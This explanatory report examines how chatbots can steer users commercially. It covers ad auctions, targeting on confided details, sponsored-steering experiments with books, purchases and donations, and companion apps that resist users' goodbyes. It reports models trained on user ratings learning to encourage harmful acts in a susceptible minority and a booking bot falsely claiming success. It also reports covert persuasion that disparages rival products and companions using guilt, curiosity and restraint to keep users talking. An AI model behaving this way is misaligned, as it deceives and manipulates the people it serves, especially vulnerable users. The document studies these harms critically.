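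In this example, relevance kept the higher bidder from winning, but the drink's maker could still win by bidding $7, for a score of 0.14. More importantly, the chance of a click doesn't measure benefit, since an exhausted person may be very likely to click on a remedy that doesn't work. OpenAI says its system accounts for expected relevance and outcomes and is meant to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but how well the auction serves users is limited by how well it measures value to them.

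An advertisement placed beside an answer does not change the answer. ChatGPT's advertisements appear below the reply, and OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it always labels them and that they do not influence the answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing finished advertisements between paragraphs. The model first writes an answer without advertising, and the system keeps all its sentences in their original order. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, and the platform estimates how well each category fits each gap in the text.

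An airline might bid $2 to appear in an answer about a trip to New York. If the ad's estimated fit is 0.6 after the paragraph on transport and 0.1 after the one on hotels, the bid counts as $1.20 after the first paragraph and $0.20 after the second. The advertiser never sees the user's question, and the platform can check each advertisement before anyone reads it.

Other designs put the paid message in the answer itself. In an early proposal, *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023), the system writes an answer and then a modified version for each candidate advertisement. It runs an auction based on bids and predictions. Xu and colleagues describe later designs in which advertisers bid on the answer while the model is still writing it. They object that the model may invent claims about the product and that readers can struggle to recognise a subtly blended advertisement.

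The woman with insomnia can discount an ad for the drink if it appears in a labelled box under the answer, but she has no such warning if the chatbot works the drink into a sympathetic paragraph about her week.

Labels also affect where people want to see advertisements. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of answers that differed only in where the same advertisement appeared. Some people saw it with a "Sponsored" label and some without. People tended to dislike the more visible positions, and the label shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. Advertisers want their advertisements to be noticed, so they have a reason to prefer positions that users like less. The participants only compared texts, and the study did not record real clicks or purchases.

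### Targeting based on what users confide

Targeting starts when a system infers from a conversation which products might interest the user. If a user writes "I haven't slept properly since the divorce", the system infers an interest in sleep remedies, and perhaps also in lawyers, flats and dating apps. It can then use these interests to select an advertisement or decide how to word a recommendation.

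ChatGPT uses at least the current conversation to choose advertisements. During its advertising test, OpenAI also used past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that the system uses the current topic but not past chats or memories. According to OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, the information used depends on the user's country and settings, and may also include context from wider use of ChatGPT. Two people who type the same question can therefore see advertisements chosen from very different amounts of information.

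OpenAI says that it does not give advertisers access to chats or memories, and its policy is to keep advertisements out of sensitive contexts. But a seller can reach people in a particular situation without reading their messages if the platform matches advertisements to users. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) noted that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using chat history to personalise advertisements.

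In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on its other services. It said it would not use conversations about some sensitive topics, including health, to show advertisements. That exclusion depends on how the system classifies a conversation, so it may not cover a person who complains about being lonely and awake at three in the morning, because they have not clearly mentioned a health problem.

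Using private details to word a message could be more powerful than using them to choose the product. Lachman (2026), in *Your AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Your Behaviour*, imagines a chatbot that mentions a user's average of 5.4 hours' sleep and her partner's return to work. The chatbot then suggests a new sleep medication, tells her she would pay $15, and offers an appointment during a gap in her calendar. Lachman writes that this could feel like advice from a thoughtful friend or from a manipulative stranger who has read her diary.

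A model can also treat rich and poor customers differently without being instructed to. In the flight experiment, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the customers whose details suggested wealth and to 49% of those whose details suggested a low income. But the wealthier customers wanted to attend a concert or take a holiday, while the poorer ones had to deal with family emergencies and similar problems, so some models may have been responding to need as much as to income.

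This difference usually protected poorer customers. But when Wu and colleagues told the models that a user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

### Manipulation learned from feedback

A model can learn to manipulate people even without a sponsor or an instruction to do so. Developers often adjust a model by rewarding the replies that people rate highly. Ratings from users are free and plentiful, and satisfied users are likely to come back. But a reply can earn a good rating by helping the user or by flattering, misleading or indulging them, and training on ratings alone rewards both kinds of reply.

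*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in simulations. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. It talked with users played by other language models, which gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process.

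In the therapy-style setting, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or becoming violent, and rewarded replies that supported the wish. The original model responded appropriately in almost every case, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging these users and even advising them how to go ahead.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

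Not every therapy user would reward bad advice, so the researchers also trained models on mixed groups. Most of the simulated users rewarded good advice, while a minority gave high ratings for harmful encouragement. Background information portrayed this minority as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and treat everyone else properly, because this earned the highest ratings. The same pattern appeared when the background did not describe the minority as gullible.

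This result matters for therapy and companion apps, where the users who depend most on the chatbot may also be the ones who reward it for saying what they want to hear. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the problem. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

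The safeguards worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but it then learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

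All of this evidence comes from small models from 2024 and simulated users whose reactions the researchers designed. It shows that the training process can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does. A milder version of the problem has since appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The episode suggests that ratings can push a chatbot towards telling people what they want to hear, but it did not show that ChatGPT had singled out susceptible users.

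Training signals other than ratings can also have such side effects. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer without using any feedback from users, and the models became less accurate and more sycophantic. An operator can therefore end up with a chatbot that exploits people's trust even if every decision seemed to be about making it more pleasant.

### Why the reply alone does not show the cause

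Suppose an investigator has only the sentence the woman read, which said that many people in her position have found relief with a certain magnesium drink. An instruction in the system prompt could have produced it. So could an advertising system that rewrote the answer, with or without details from her earlier chats. The model could also have learned from ratings that tired people like simple remedies. Or the explanation may be innocent, and the model is repeating praise for magnesium that was common in its training data from the internet.

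Asking the chatbot for its reasons would not establish whether a seller's aim shaped its reply. Williams and colleagues trained models to please users, and the models' written reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. When the researchers asked for an explanation afterwards, the models' answers tended to present the advice as harmless. These explanations may not reflect what produced the reply.

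More conversations would help mainly if the investigator could change one thing at a time. Wu and colleagues could attribute the models' choices to sponsorship because they wrote the system prompt and picked the sponsors at random. An outsider can vary only the user's side of the conversation. If the recommendation changes with the user's apparent income or mood, the system is responding to personal details, but the cause could be an instruction, an advertising system or training. A test account with the profile of a confident, independent adult would probably miss a model that misbehaves with only 2% of users.

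The companies hold the records that could separate these explanations, including the system prompt, the log of which advertisements competed and won, the data retrieved about the user, and the rewards used in training. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that without access to training data and methods, users cannot check whether a company has tuned the answers to favour a product. Lachman adds that personalised messages leave no public trace, whereas journalists and rivals can see a misleading billboard.

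Each cause of manipulation needs a different remedy. The operator can delete an instruction in a minute, label an advertisement or move it out of the answer, and stop the advertising system from reading past chats. None of these steps would change a model that had learned from people's ratings to manipulate them, because the learned behavior would remain after the sponsor had gone.

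## How far a chatbot can change what people choose and buy

Tests with invented customers cannot show whether real people would follow a chatbot's recommendations, but experiments with real people suggest that many do. When researchers told a chatbot to promote certain books, shoppers chose one of those books about 61% of the time, compared with 22% when a search page listed them first. Most of the shoppers did not notice any steering. However, the experiments so far have involved cheap or imaginary products and chatbots that people had only just started using.

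### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US to choose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books shown to each person as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore on average no better or worse than the others, and a person who ignored all promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

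One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of each page. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that suggested five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In the placement version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the persuasion version, its instructions were to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. A third version added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label beside those products. In the last version, the chatbot had to persuade people without letting them notice.

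| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any steering | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
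| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The gap of 4.4 points could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points, so the operator's instructions mattered far more than the conversational format.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, three American (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models in how often people chose sponsored books. Models differed widely in Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test, but the system prompt there only asked them to give sponsors priority. A model that resists a mild request may still comply with a direct order to persuade. The book experiment could also have missed moderate differences, because it had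 only about 80 people per model in each version.

Participants were probably easier to steer than shoppers would be, because they paid nothing for the book and the researchers had asked them not to look up other information about it online. But choosing the sponsored books at random probably made steering harder, because a real advertiser would try to promote thrillers to people who like thrillers.

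### Choosing against one's own interest

Shoppers lost little by taking a sponsored book, since it was as good as any other. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could also move people towards options that were bad for them. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations. About half the participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The rest decided how to cope with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

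Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products were a suspiciously cheap item available only for pre-order, an expensive item with features the buyer did not need, and an item with a low initial price but a costly subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing from the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. A neutral chatbot tried to help them. A manipulative chatbot's instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a hidden target among the harmful options, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. The third chatbot had the same aim and a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt.

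| Change in the user's preferred option | Neutral chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and listed tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed tables, which match its results section. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for harmful shifts in purchases with the first two chatbots. The paper does not explain the difference, but the conclusion is the same with either set. "Towards a harmful option" includes people who moved from one harmful option to another, so 61.4% is not the share who abandoned a good choice.

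In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, giving the chatbot a hidden aim made harmful shifts more common by 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems, so people seem to have been about equally easy to steer in both. The researchers conclude that people were easier to sway about purchases because harmful shifts were more common there, but that was also true with the neutral chatbot. The experiment gives no reason to think that an emotional topic makes manipulation much more effective or protects people from it.

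Participants rated imaginary options for somebody in a described situation. They didn't buy a tracker or follow the advice about a friend, and they might have been more careful with their own money or friendships.

### Giving away real money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes a donation experiment that compared AI with professional fundraisers, using very small amounts of real money. The 18 fundraisers came from a British company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

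The 2,888 participants chatted by text with a human fundraiser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or, in a comparison group, with an AI about a neutral subject. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Afterwards, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

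The AI was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve, which at least resembles rational persuasion. The experiment therefore shows how effective a chatbot can be at obtaining money, but provides little evidence about manipulation. It also removed some of the fundraisers' advantages, since they could not use their voices, meet people in person or paste in prepared text.

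The results still matter for commercial agents because a company could use the same skill to sell its products, and a chatbot can talk to far more customers than a sales team can.

### Running down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' sales tactics into six that made a book more appealing and five that made it less appealing. They then used three language models to check the descriptions of sponsored and other books for these tactics, and counted a tactic only if all three models detected it.

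In the persuasion version, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language to praise sponsored books almost every time, but hardly ever did so for other books. They often tied the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. They also made claims about its reception that could not be confirmed from the catalogue, though plainly false claims were rare.

The chatbots were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to the other books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to describe them in a flat, perfunctory way. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A chatbot might explain at length why a sponsored novel suits a reader who loves family sagas, and then describe its rival, perhaps accurately, as a historical novel that some people find slow.

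These slights to the other books predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored one. The researchers calculated a gap for each tactic in each conversation. For caveats, the gap is the share of unsponsored books with a caveat minus the share of sponsored books with one. It is 1 if the chatbot warned about all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones, and 0 if it treated both alike. They then fitted a model of this form:

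chance of a sponsored choice = starting level + sum of (coefficient × gap) for all the tactics

The predicted chance of a sponsored choice started from a level that depended on the version of the chatbot and the language model behind it. If two conversations differed only in the caveat gap, the predicted chance was 20.9 percentage points higher with a gap of 1 than with a gap of 0, and about 10 points higher with a gap of 0.5. The coefficient was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 for references to the reader's tastes. Superlatives had no clear association with choices, but nearly every conversation contained them, so there was little variation to learn from.

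These coefficients are associations. The researchers randomly assigned which chatbots had to persuade, so they can conclude that the instruction caused more sponsored choices. But each chatbot picked its own tactics as the conversation went on. If a reader had vague tastes, the alternatives may have been easier to dismiss, and the reader may also have been easier to persuade whatever the chatbot wrote. In that case, caveats and sponsored choices would occur together even if the caveats had no effect.

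It is also uncertain why concealed persuasion was weaker. Chatbots told to hide their intent used fewer caveats and described the other books more fully. These and other differences in language statistically accounted for over 90% of the 20.5-point drop in sponsored choices, but they may not have caused it. To find out, researchers would have to assign the tactics at random, for example by telling only half of the chatbots to attach caveats to rival books.

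### Why listed tactics added so little

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, giving the manipulative chatbot a list of psychological tactics did not produce more harmful shifts. This does not show that tactics are useless, because the chatbot without the list came up with its own. Like the other chatbot, it was given the user's personality traits and instructed to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions and choose a strategy before replying. GPT-4o had presumably also learned a lot about selling from its training data.

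The chatbot with the list also rarely used the list's more aggressive tactics. It more often associated the harmful option with pleasant feelings, flattered the user, or drew attention away from drawbacks. It used false urgency in 3% of its replies about purchases and guilt in about 2%. And each group had only around 40 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the list.

A company does not need expertise in psychology to manipulate users with a chatbot, because it can give a capable model a target and let the model choose the tactics. An inspector who reads the system prompt can therefore miss the manipulation, since the prompt may not mention guilt or urgency even if the chatbot uses both.

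The amount of information in a reply may matter more than psychological tactics. In separate experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, whose replies averaged 54 words to the AI's 294. When the researchers made the AI write at about the same length and speed as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

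That result comes from policy arguments and may not explain book sales. But the chatbots in the bookshop also wrote much more about the product they were promoting, and a long, detailed answer can easily look thorough.

### Why so few people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and those who said yes named the books they thought the chatbot had favoured. With open persuasion, only 22% reported steering, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues scored detection accuracy as zero for anyone who reported no steering. On this measure, accuracy was 17.9% with open persuasion, 35.1% with labels and a warning, 9.5% with concealment, 3.6% for chat with placement, and 2.9% for the search page.

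The main difficulty for shoppers was noticing that they were being steered. A shopper sees one set of recommendations and has no way to compare it with what an assistant that wasn't paid to promote anything would have written. Personal advice makes the steering even harder to notice, because an honest bookseller would also be enthusiastic about one book and have doubts about another.

Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants directly about manipulation, but some mentioned it when giving their overall impressions. In the conversations about purchases, 13% of people whose chatbot had a hidden aim mentioned signs of influence, as did 29% of those whose chatbot also had the list of tactics. In the emotional conversations, the figures were 8% and 10%.

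Several things may explain the difference. Someone making a purchase has a budget, prices and reviews to check the chatbot's advice against, so they can see when it keeps defending an option that costs too much. Someone asking how to handle a quarrel with a friend has no similar information. In emotional conversations, the chatbot with the list also relied more on pleasant feelings and almost never used urgency, so its steering sounded more like ordinary comfort. People also may not expect someone who is comforting them to have a hidden aim.

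The study did not test these explanations, and the percentages are based on small numbers of people. Across both manipulative chatbots, 16 of 76 people mentioned influence in the conversations about purchases, and 7 of 78 did in the emotional ones. Some others may have noticed it but not thought it worth mentioning. But most participants called the manipulative chatbots helpful in both settings, so a user's good opinion of a chatbot is poor evidence that it acts in their interest.

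### Whether "Sponsored" labels work

Labels and a warning made people more aware of the steering, but it is unclear whether they changed many choices. People who saw them chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the disclosure may have helped somewhat. The researchers tested the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

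People who saw labels and a warning still chose sponsored books 29 points more often than people in the neutral chat, where the chatbot only put those books first. The labels did not make the chatbots less persuasive. The chatbots used nearly the same tactics as they did without labels, and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Much of the steering also came from caveats in the descriptions of the other books, while the label marked only the promoted book.

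Part of this result has an innocent explanation. The sponsored books were as good as the others, so a shopper who saw the label could sensibly still take one that appealed to them. The label might work better when the sponsored product is clearly worse or more expensive than a rival, as long as the chatbot mentions the rival.

Many people do not notice when a chatbot's advertising is labeled. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for about half an hour for writing, planning and other tasks. Some of the chatbots promoted products in their replies, with or without a blue "Sponsored" link in the corner. Participants did not know the study was about advertising. Around half of those shown the link said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked it.

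More people questioned the chatbot itself. About 18 asked it about the advertisements or tried to get rid of them, which did not always help. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Another found that it had inserted a mention of the design tool Canva into a job application letter.

When a GPT-4o chatbot included unlabeled advertisements in its replies, people rated the replies as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements. Some mistook the product links for sources. When the advertisements were labeled, people trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to follow its suggestions. Tang and colleagues tested only about 30 people per group and measured opinions, not purchases. Still, the results suggest that operators have an incentive to make the label easy to miss, because people who notice it trust the chatbot less.

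Ai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 judgments on where to place advertisements, but they did not ask whether the label itself made people less likely to click. The judgments therefore do not settle whether labels protect buyers.

### Whether people stood by their choices

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a $1 bonus instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, since participants would readily have given up a book they had accepted only under pressure.

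That may be right, but the test also shows that most participants cared little about the books. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet around two thirds of people preferred $1. In a pilot with a $2 bonus, almost everyone took the money. Customers who hardly mind which product they get may be easier for a chatbot to sway.

The researchers then explained the experiment, told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again. In the persuasion version, 26 of the people who had kept their book, about one in six, now took the dollar, and five people switched the other way. The book had not changed, so the 26 seem to have objected to how they had come to choose it, as one would expect if manipulation is a harm in itself. With the search page, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

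After the full explanation, people who had seen labels and a warning changed their minds about as much as people who had not. Those who had seen them already knew that the chatbot was promoting some books, so the explanation evidently added something. It described the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, which a one-word label does not convey.

Other effects faded with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026 and gave those from the donation experiment another £1. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much people donated. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months.

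This is less reassuring for customers than for voters. A seller needs the effect to last only until the customer pays, and an agent that people use every day can try to persuade them again before the next payment.

### Long relationships, costly purchases and people in need

None of these experiments tested a sales pitch from a chatbot that the user already trusts and confides in, which is the situation that matters most for therapy and companion apps. The book buyers had a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the donors' conversations lasted about ten minutes. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated use could build trust or make people more sceptical. A message from a friend can be unusually effective, but the same may not be true of one from an AI companion.

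In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, relationship-seeking models made people slightly more reliant on advice, but the models didn't promote any products, so the trial couldn't show whether warmth makes promotion more effective. A direct test would randomly assign people to a warm or a plain chatbot for several weeks, and then have half of each group's chatbots promote a product. Warmth would have made promotion more effective if promotion raised sales more with the warm chatbot than with the plain one, for example by 45 points rather than 30.

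The effect on expensive purchases is just as uncertain. Someone about to spend $3,000 on a course of treatment has more reason to compare prices and ask a friend than someone choosing a free book. But treatments are harder to judge than books, so a buyer may have to rely on the adviser.

Patients are largely missing from this evidence. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness to avoid distressing them. This was sensible, but it ruled out many of the people who would consult a health or therapy chatbot. Illness could make people easier to persuade because they are desperate for a remedy, or much harder to persuade after years of failed remedies.

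The experiments also did not include people in love with an AI character. A book buyer who resists the chatbot can pick another title, but someone with an AI partner is often being sold more time with that partner, and may lose it by refusing to pay.

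## Emotional pressure on users who try to leave

Many people say goodbye to an AI companion as they would to a friend, typing something like "I should go to bed" before they close the app. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), the business researcher Julian De Freitas calls this a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to leave, and one that operators are tempted to exploit if their app earns money from engagement. The goodbye gives the operator a chance to respond before the user is gone. Website operators usually have to guess when a visitor is leaving, for instance from a cursor moving towards the close button.

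Politeness makes a user's goodbye easy to exploit. People usually end a conversation together. One says they have to go, the other accepts, and leaving before that feels rude. If an AI companion answers a goodbye with a question or a hurt remark, the user has to leave rudely or write another message. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, pointed out to Karpas that this pressure works even on people who know the companion is software (*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, 2026).

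De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often people say goodbye. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008. The share was about 12% for both Flourish, a wellness companion, and an earlier experiment on loneliness.

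Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and at some of the longest lengths, more than half of conversations included one. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to signal that they are leaving. But length alone may explain part of the increase, because the search covered whole conversations and a longer one has more chances to include a word like "bye".

### How six apps answered a goodbye

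De Freitas and colleagues then collected replies from six companion apps to users' farewells, 200 from each app. GPT-4o played the user, so no real person was leaving, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the companion's next reply. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

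| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond: questions that call for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out: a reward for staying | The companion offers to show a selfie it took today | 16% |
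| Restraint: the user may not go without permission | The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user had not written it | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, apparently because some replies combined two tactics.

Across the five apps other than Flourish, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. None of the 200 replies from Flourish used one.

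Many readers will have seen the higher figure of 43%, which Tangermann reported in *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You to Keep You*. It comes from the paper's first version, from August 2025. The researchers lowered it in October, though their closing discussion still refers to "nearly half". The lower figure matches the counts for the five apps, which total 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000. With Flourish included, the average is 31%.

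All these figures depend on what counts as manipulation. Two of the researchers classified the replies and almost always agreed, but the most common tactic is also the mildest. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of courtesy. Replies in which the app claimed to be hurt or refused to let the user go made up at most 13% of the 1,000, which is still a lot after only four messages.

### How much longer people stayed

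De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 online participants. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion based on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them that the required time was over and instructed them to send one of three prepared farewells. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could click a prominent "End Conversation" button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

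| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye (control) | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

People stayed longer and wrote more after every manipulative line tested than after the ordinary goodbye. The Harvard Gazette article suggests that all six tactics had this effect, but the experiment did not test ignoring the user's goodbye.

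In the paper's best-known result, manipulation increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This seems to be the increase in messages divided by the control average, (3.60 − 0.23) ÷ 0.23, or about 14.7. The ratio is so large because people in the control group wrote almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective line added 3.4 messages and 82 seconds, and the plea not to leave added 0.7 messages and 26 seconds. In every group, the standard deviation of the time spent was larger than the average, which suggests that many people left at once and a few stayed for several minutes.

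The control message, Jessie's ordinary goodbye, wished the user a calm and peaceful day, which needs no answer. The fear-of-missing-out line, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," invites the user to ask what it is. A harmless question, such as whether to save a recipe for next time, might also have kept people for another message or two. The experiment had no group that received such a question, so it can't separate the effect of emotional pressure from the ordinary habit of answering questions.

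The setting's effect on the results is also unclear. Participants left because the researchers told them to, not because they were tired or had somewhere to be. They expected to earn $3 whether or not they stayed, because they did not know that the researchers would pay them extra for the additional minutes. This gave them a reason to finish quickly, but some may have thought that answering Jessie was part of the job.

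### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each tactic's effect each feeling accounted for.

Curiosity partly explained why the fear-of-missing-out line led people to send more messages, write more words and stay longer. After each of the five tactics, anger was associated with more messages and words but not with more time, which would fit people sending a short complaint and leaving. Enjoyment explained none of the additional engagement.

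Guilt explained none of it either. The researchers had expected this, because people mostly feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and 15 minutes is too short to become close to Jessie. The result is therefore weak evidence about how guilt affects a person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had written at least once more after Jessie's reply. In 75.4% of the conversations they coded, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. This percentage excludes everyone who clicked the button straight away, but it shows that most of those who kept writing had not changed their minds.

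Among people who continued the conversation, 43% of replies were polite, 31% showed curiosity and 15% were negative, and a reply could be more than one of these. Everyone who continued after the fear-of-missing-out line was curious, and only 4% of them reacted negatively. The line that used restraint drew the most negative reactions, at 33%, including "Are you threatening me?" Yet 44% of the people who continued after that line were polite, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening. After the plea not to leave, 54% were polite. When Jessie asked one participant whether she mattered to them at all, the participant reassured her that she had been "more than enough".

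Politeness may therefore matter at least as much as the feelings included in the statistical model. The researchers did not measure politeness on a scale, so its share of the effect is unknown.

### Five minutes or fifteen

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulation works better after a longer conversation, as it should if it works through attachment. In a nationally representative sample of 1,160 US adults, half talked to the companion for 5 minutes and half for 15. The companion then gave either an ordinary goodbye or the fear-of-missing-out line. The line again kept people longer, and the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference.

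De Freitas concludes in the Harvard Gazette article that nobody should feel immune, since the tactics work on the general population after five minutes. That is fair for the tactic of leaving a sentence unfinished, but even a stranger can make people curious this way, so there was little reason to expect ten more minutes of conversation to matter. The study did not test guilt or neediness, the tactics most likely to depend on a relationship.

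The same experiment gives a better test of curiosity, because the researchers could compare average ratings between randomly assigned groups. The fear-of-missing-out line made people more curious. After the longer conversation, they rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for people who got the ordinary goodbye. The line did not make the chat more fun, as the two groups rated their enjoyment at 57 and 58 respectively.

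But curiosity, as measured, explains only a small part of the extra time. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

extra time through curiosity = increase in curiosity × extra seconds per point of curiosity

Curiosity ratings rose by about 15 points, and each point was associated with about 0.4 extra seconds, so curiosity would account for roughly 6 extra seconds. In the earlier experiment, the same line had kept people for an extra 82 seconds. The rating scale may have missed some of the curiosity, and the ratings for curiosity and enjoyment were closely related, so their effects are hard to separate. The rest of the extra time may come from people replying because they felt they should.

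### What the tactics cost the company

After the first experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit. Others replied that theirs had been "clingy" or "possessive", and one said it reminded them of an abusive former partner. This prompted De Freitas and colleagues to study whether such replies could hurt the company.

In an experiment, 1,137 US adults read a short exchange from an invented app, in which the companion answered a goodbye neutrally or with one of the five tactics. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 for the neutral reply, 74 for restraint, 70 for emotional neglect and 60 for pressure to respond. Premature exit (48) and fear of missing out (43) were not distinguishable from the neutral reply. Willingness to warn others followed the same pattern. Participants also thought the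 company more deserving of a lawsuit after restraint (37) and emotional neglect (31) than after the neutral reply (17).

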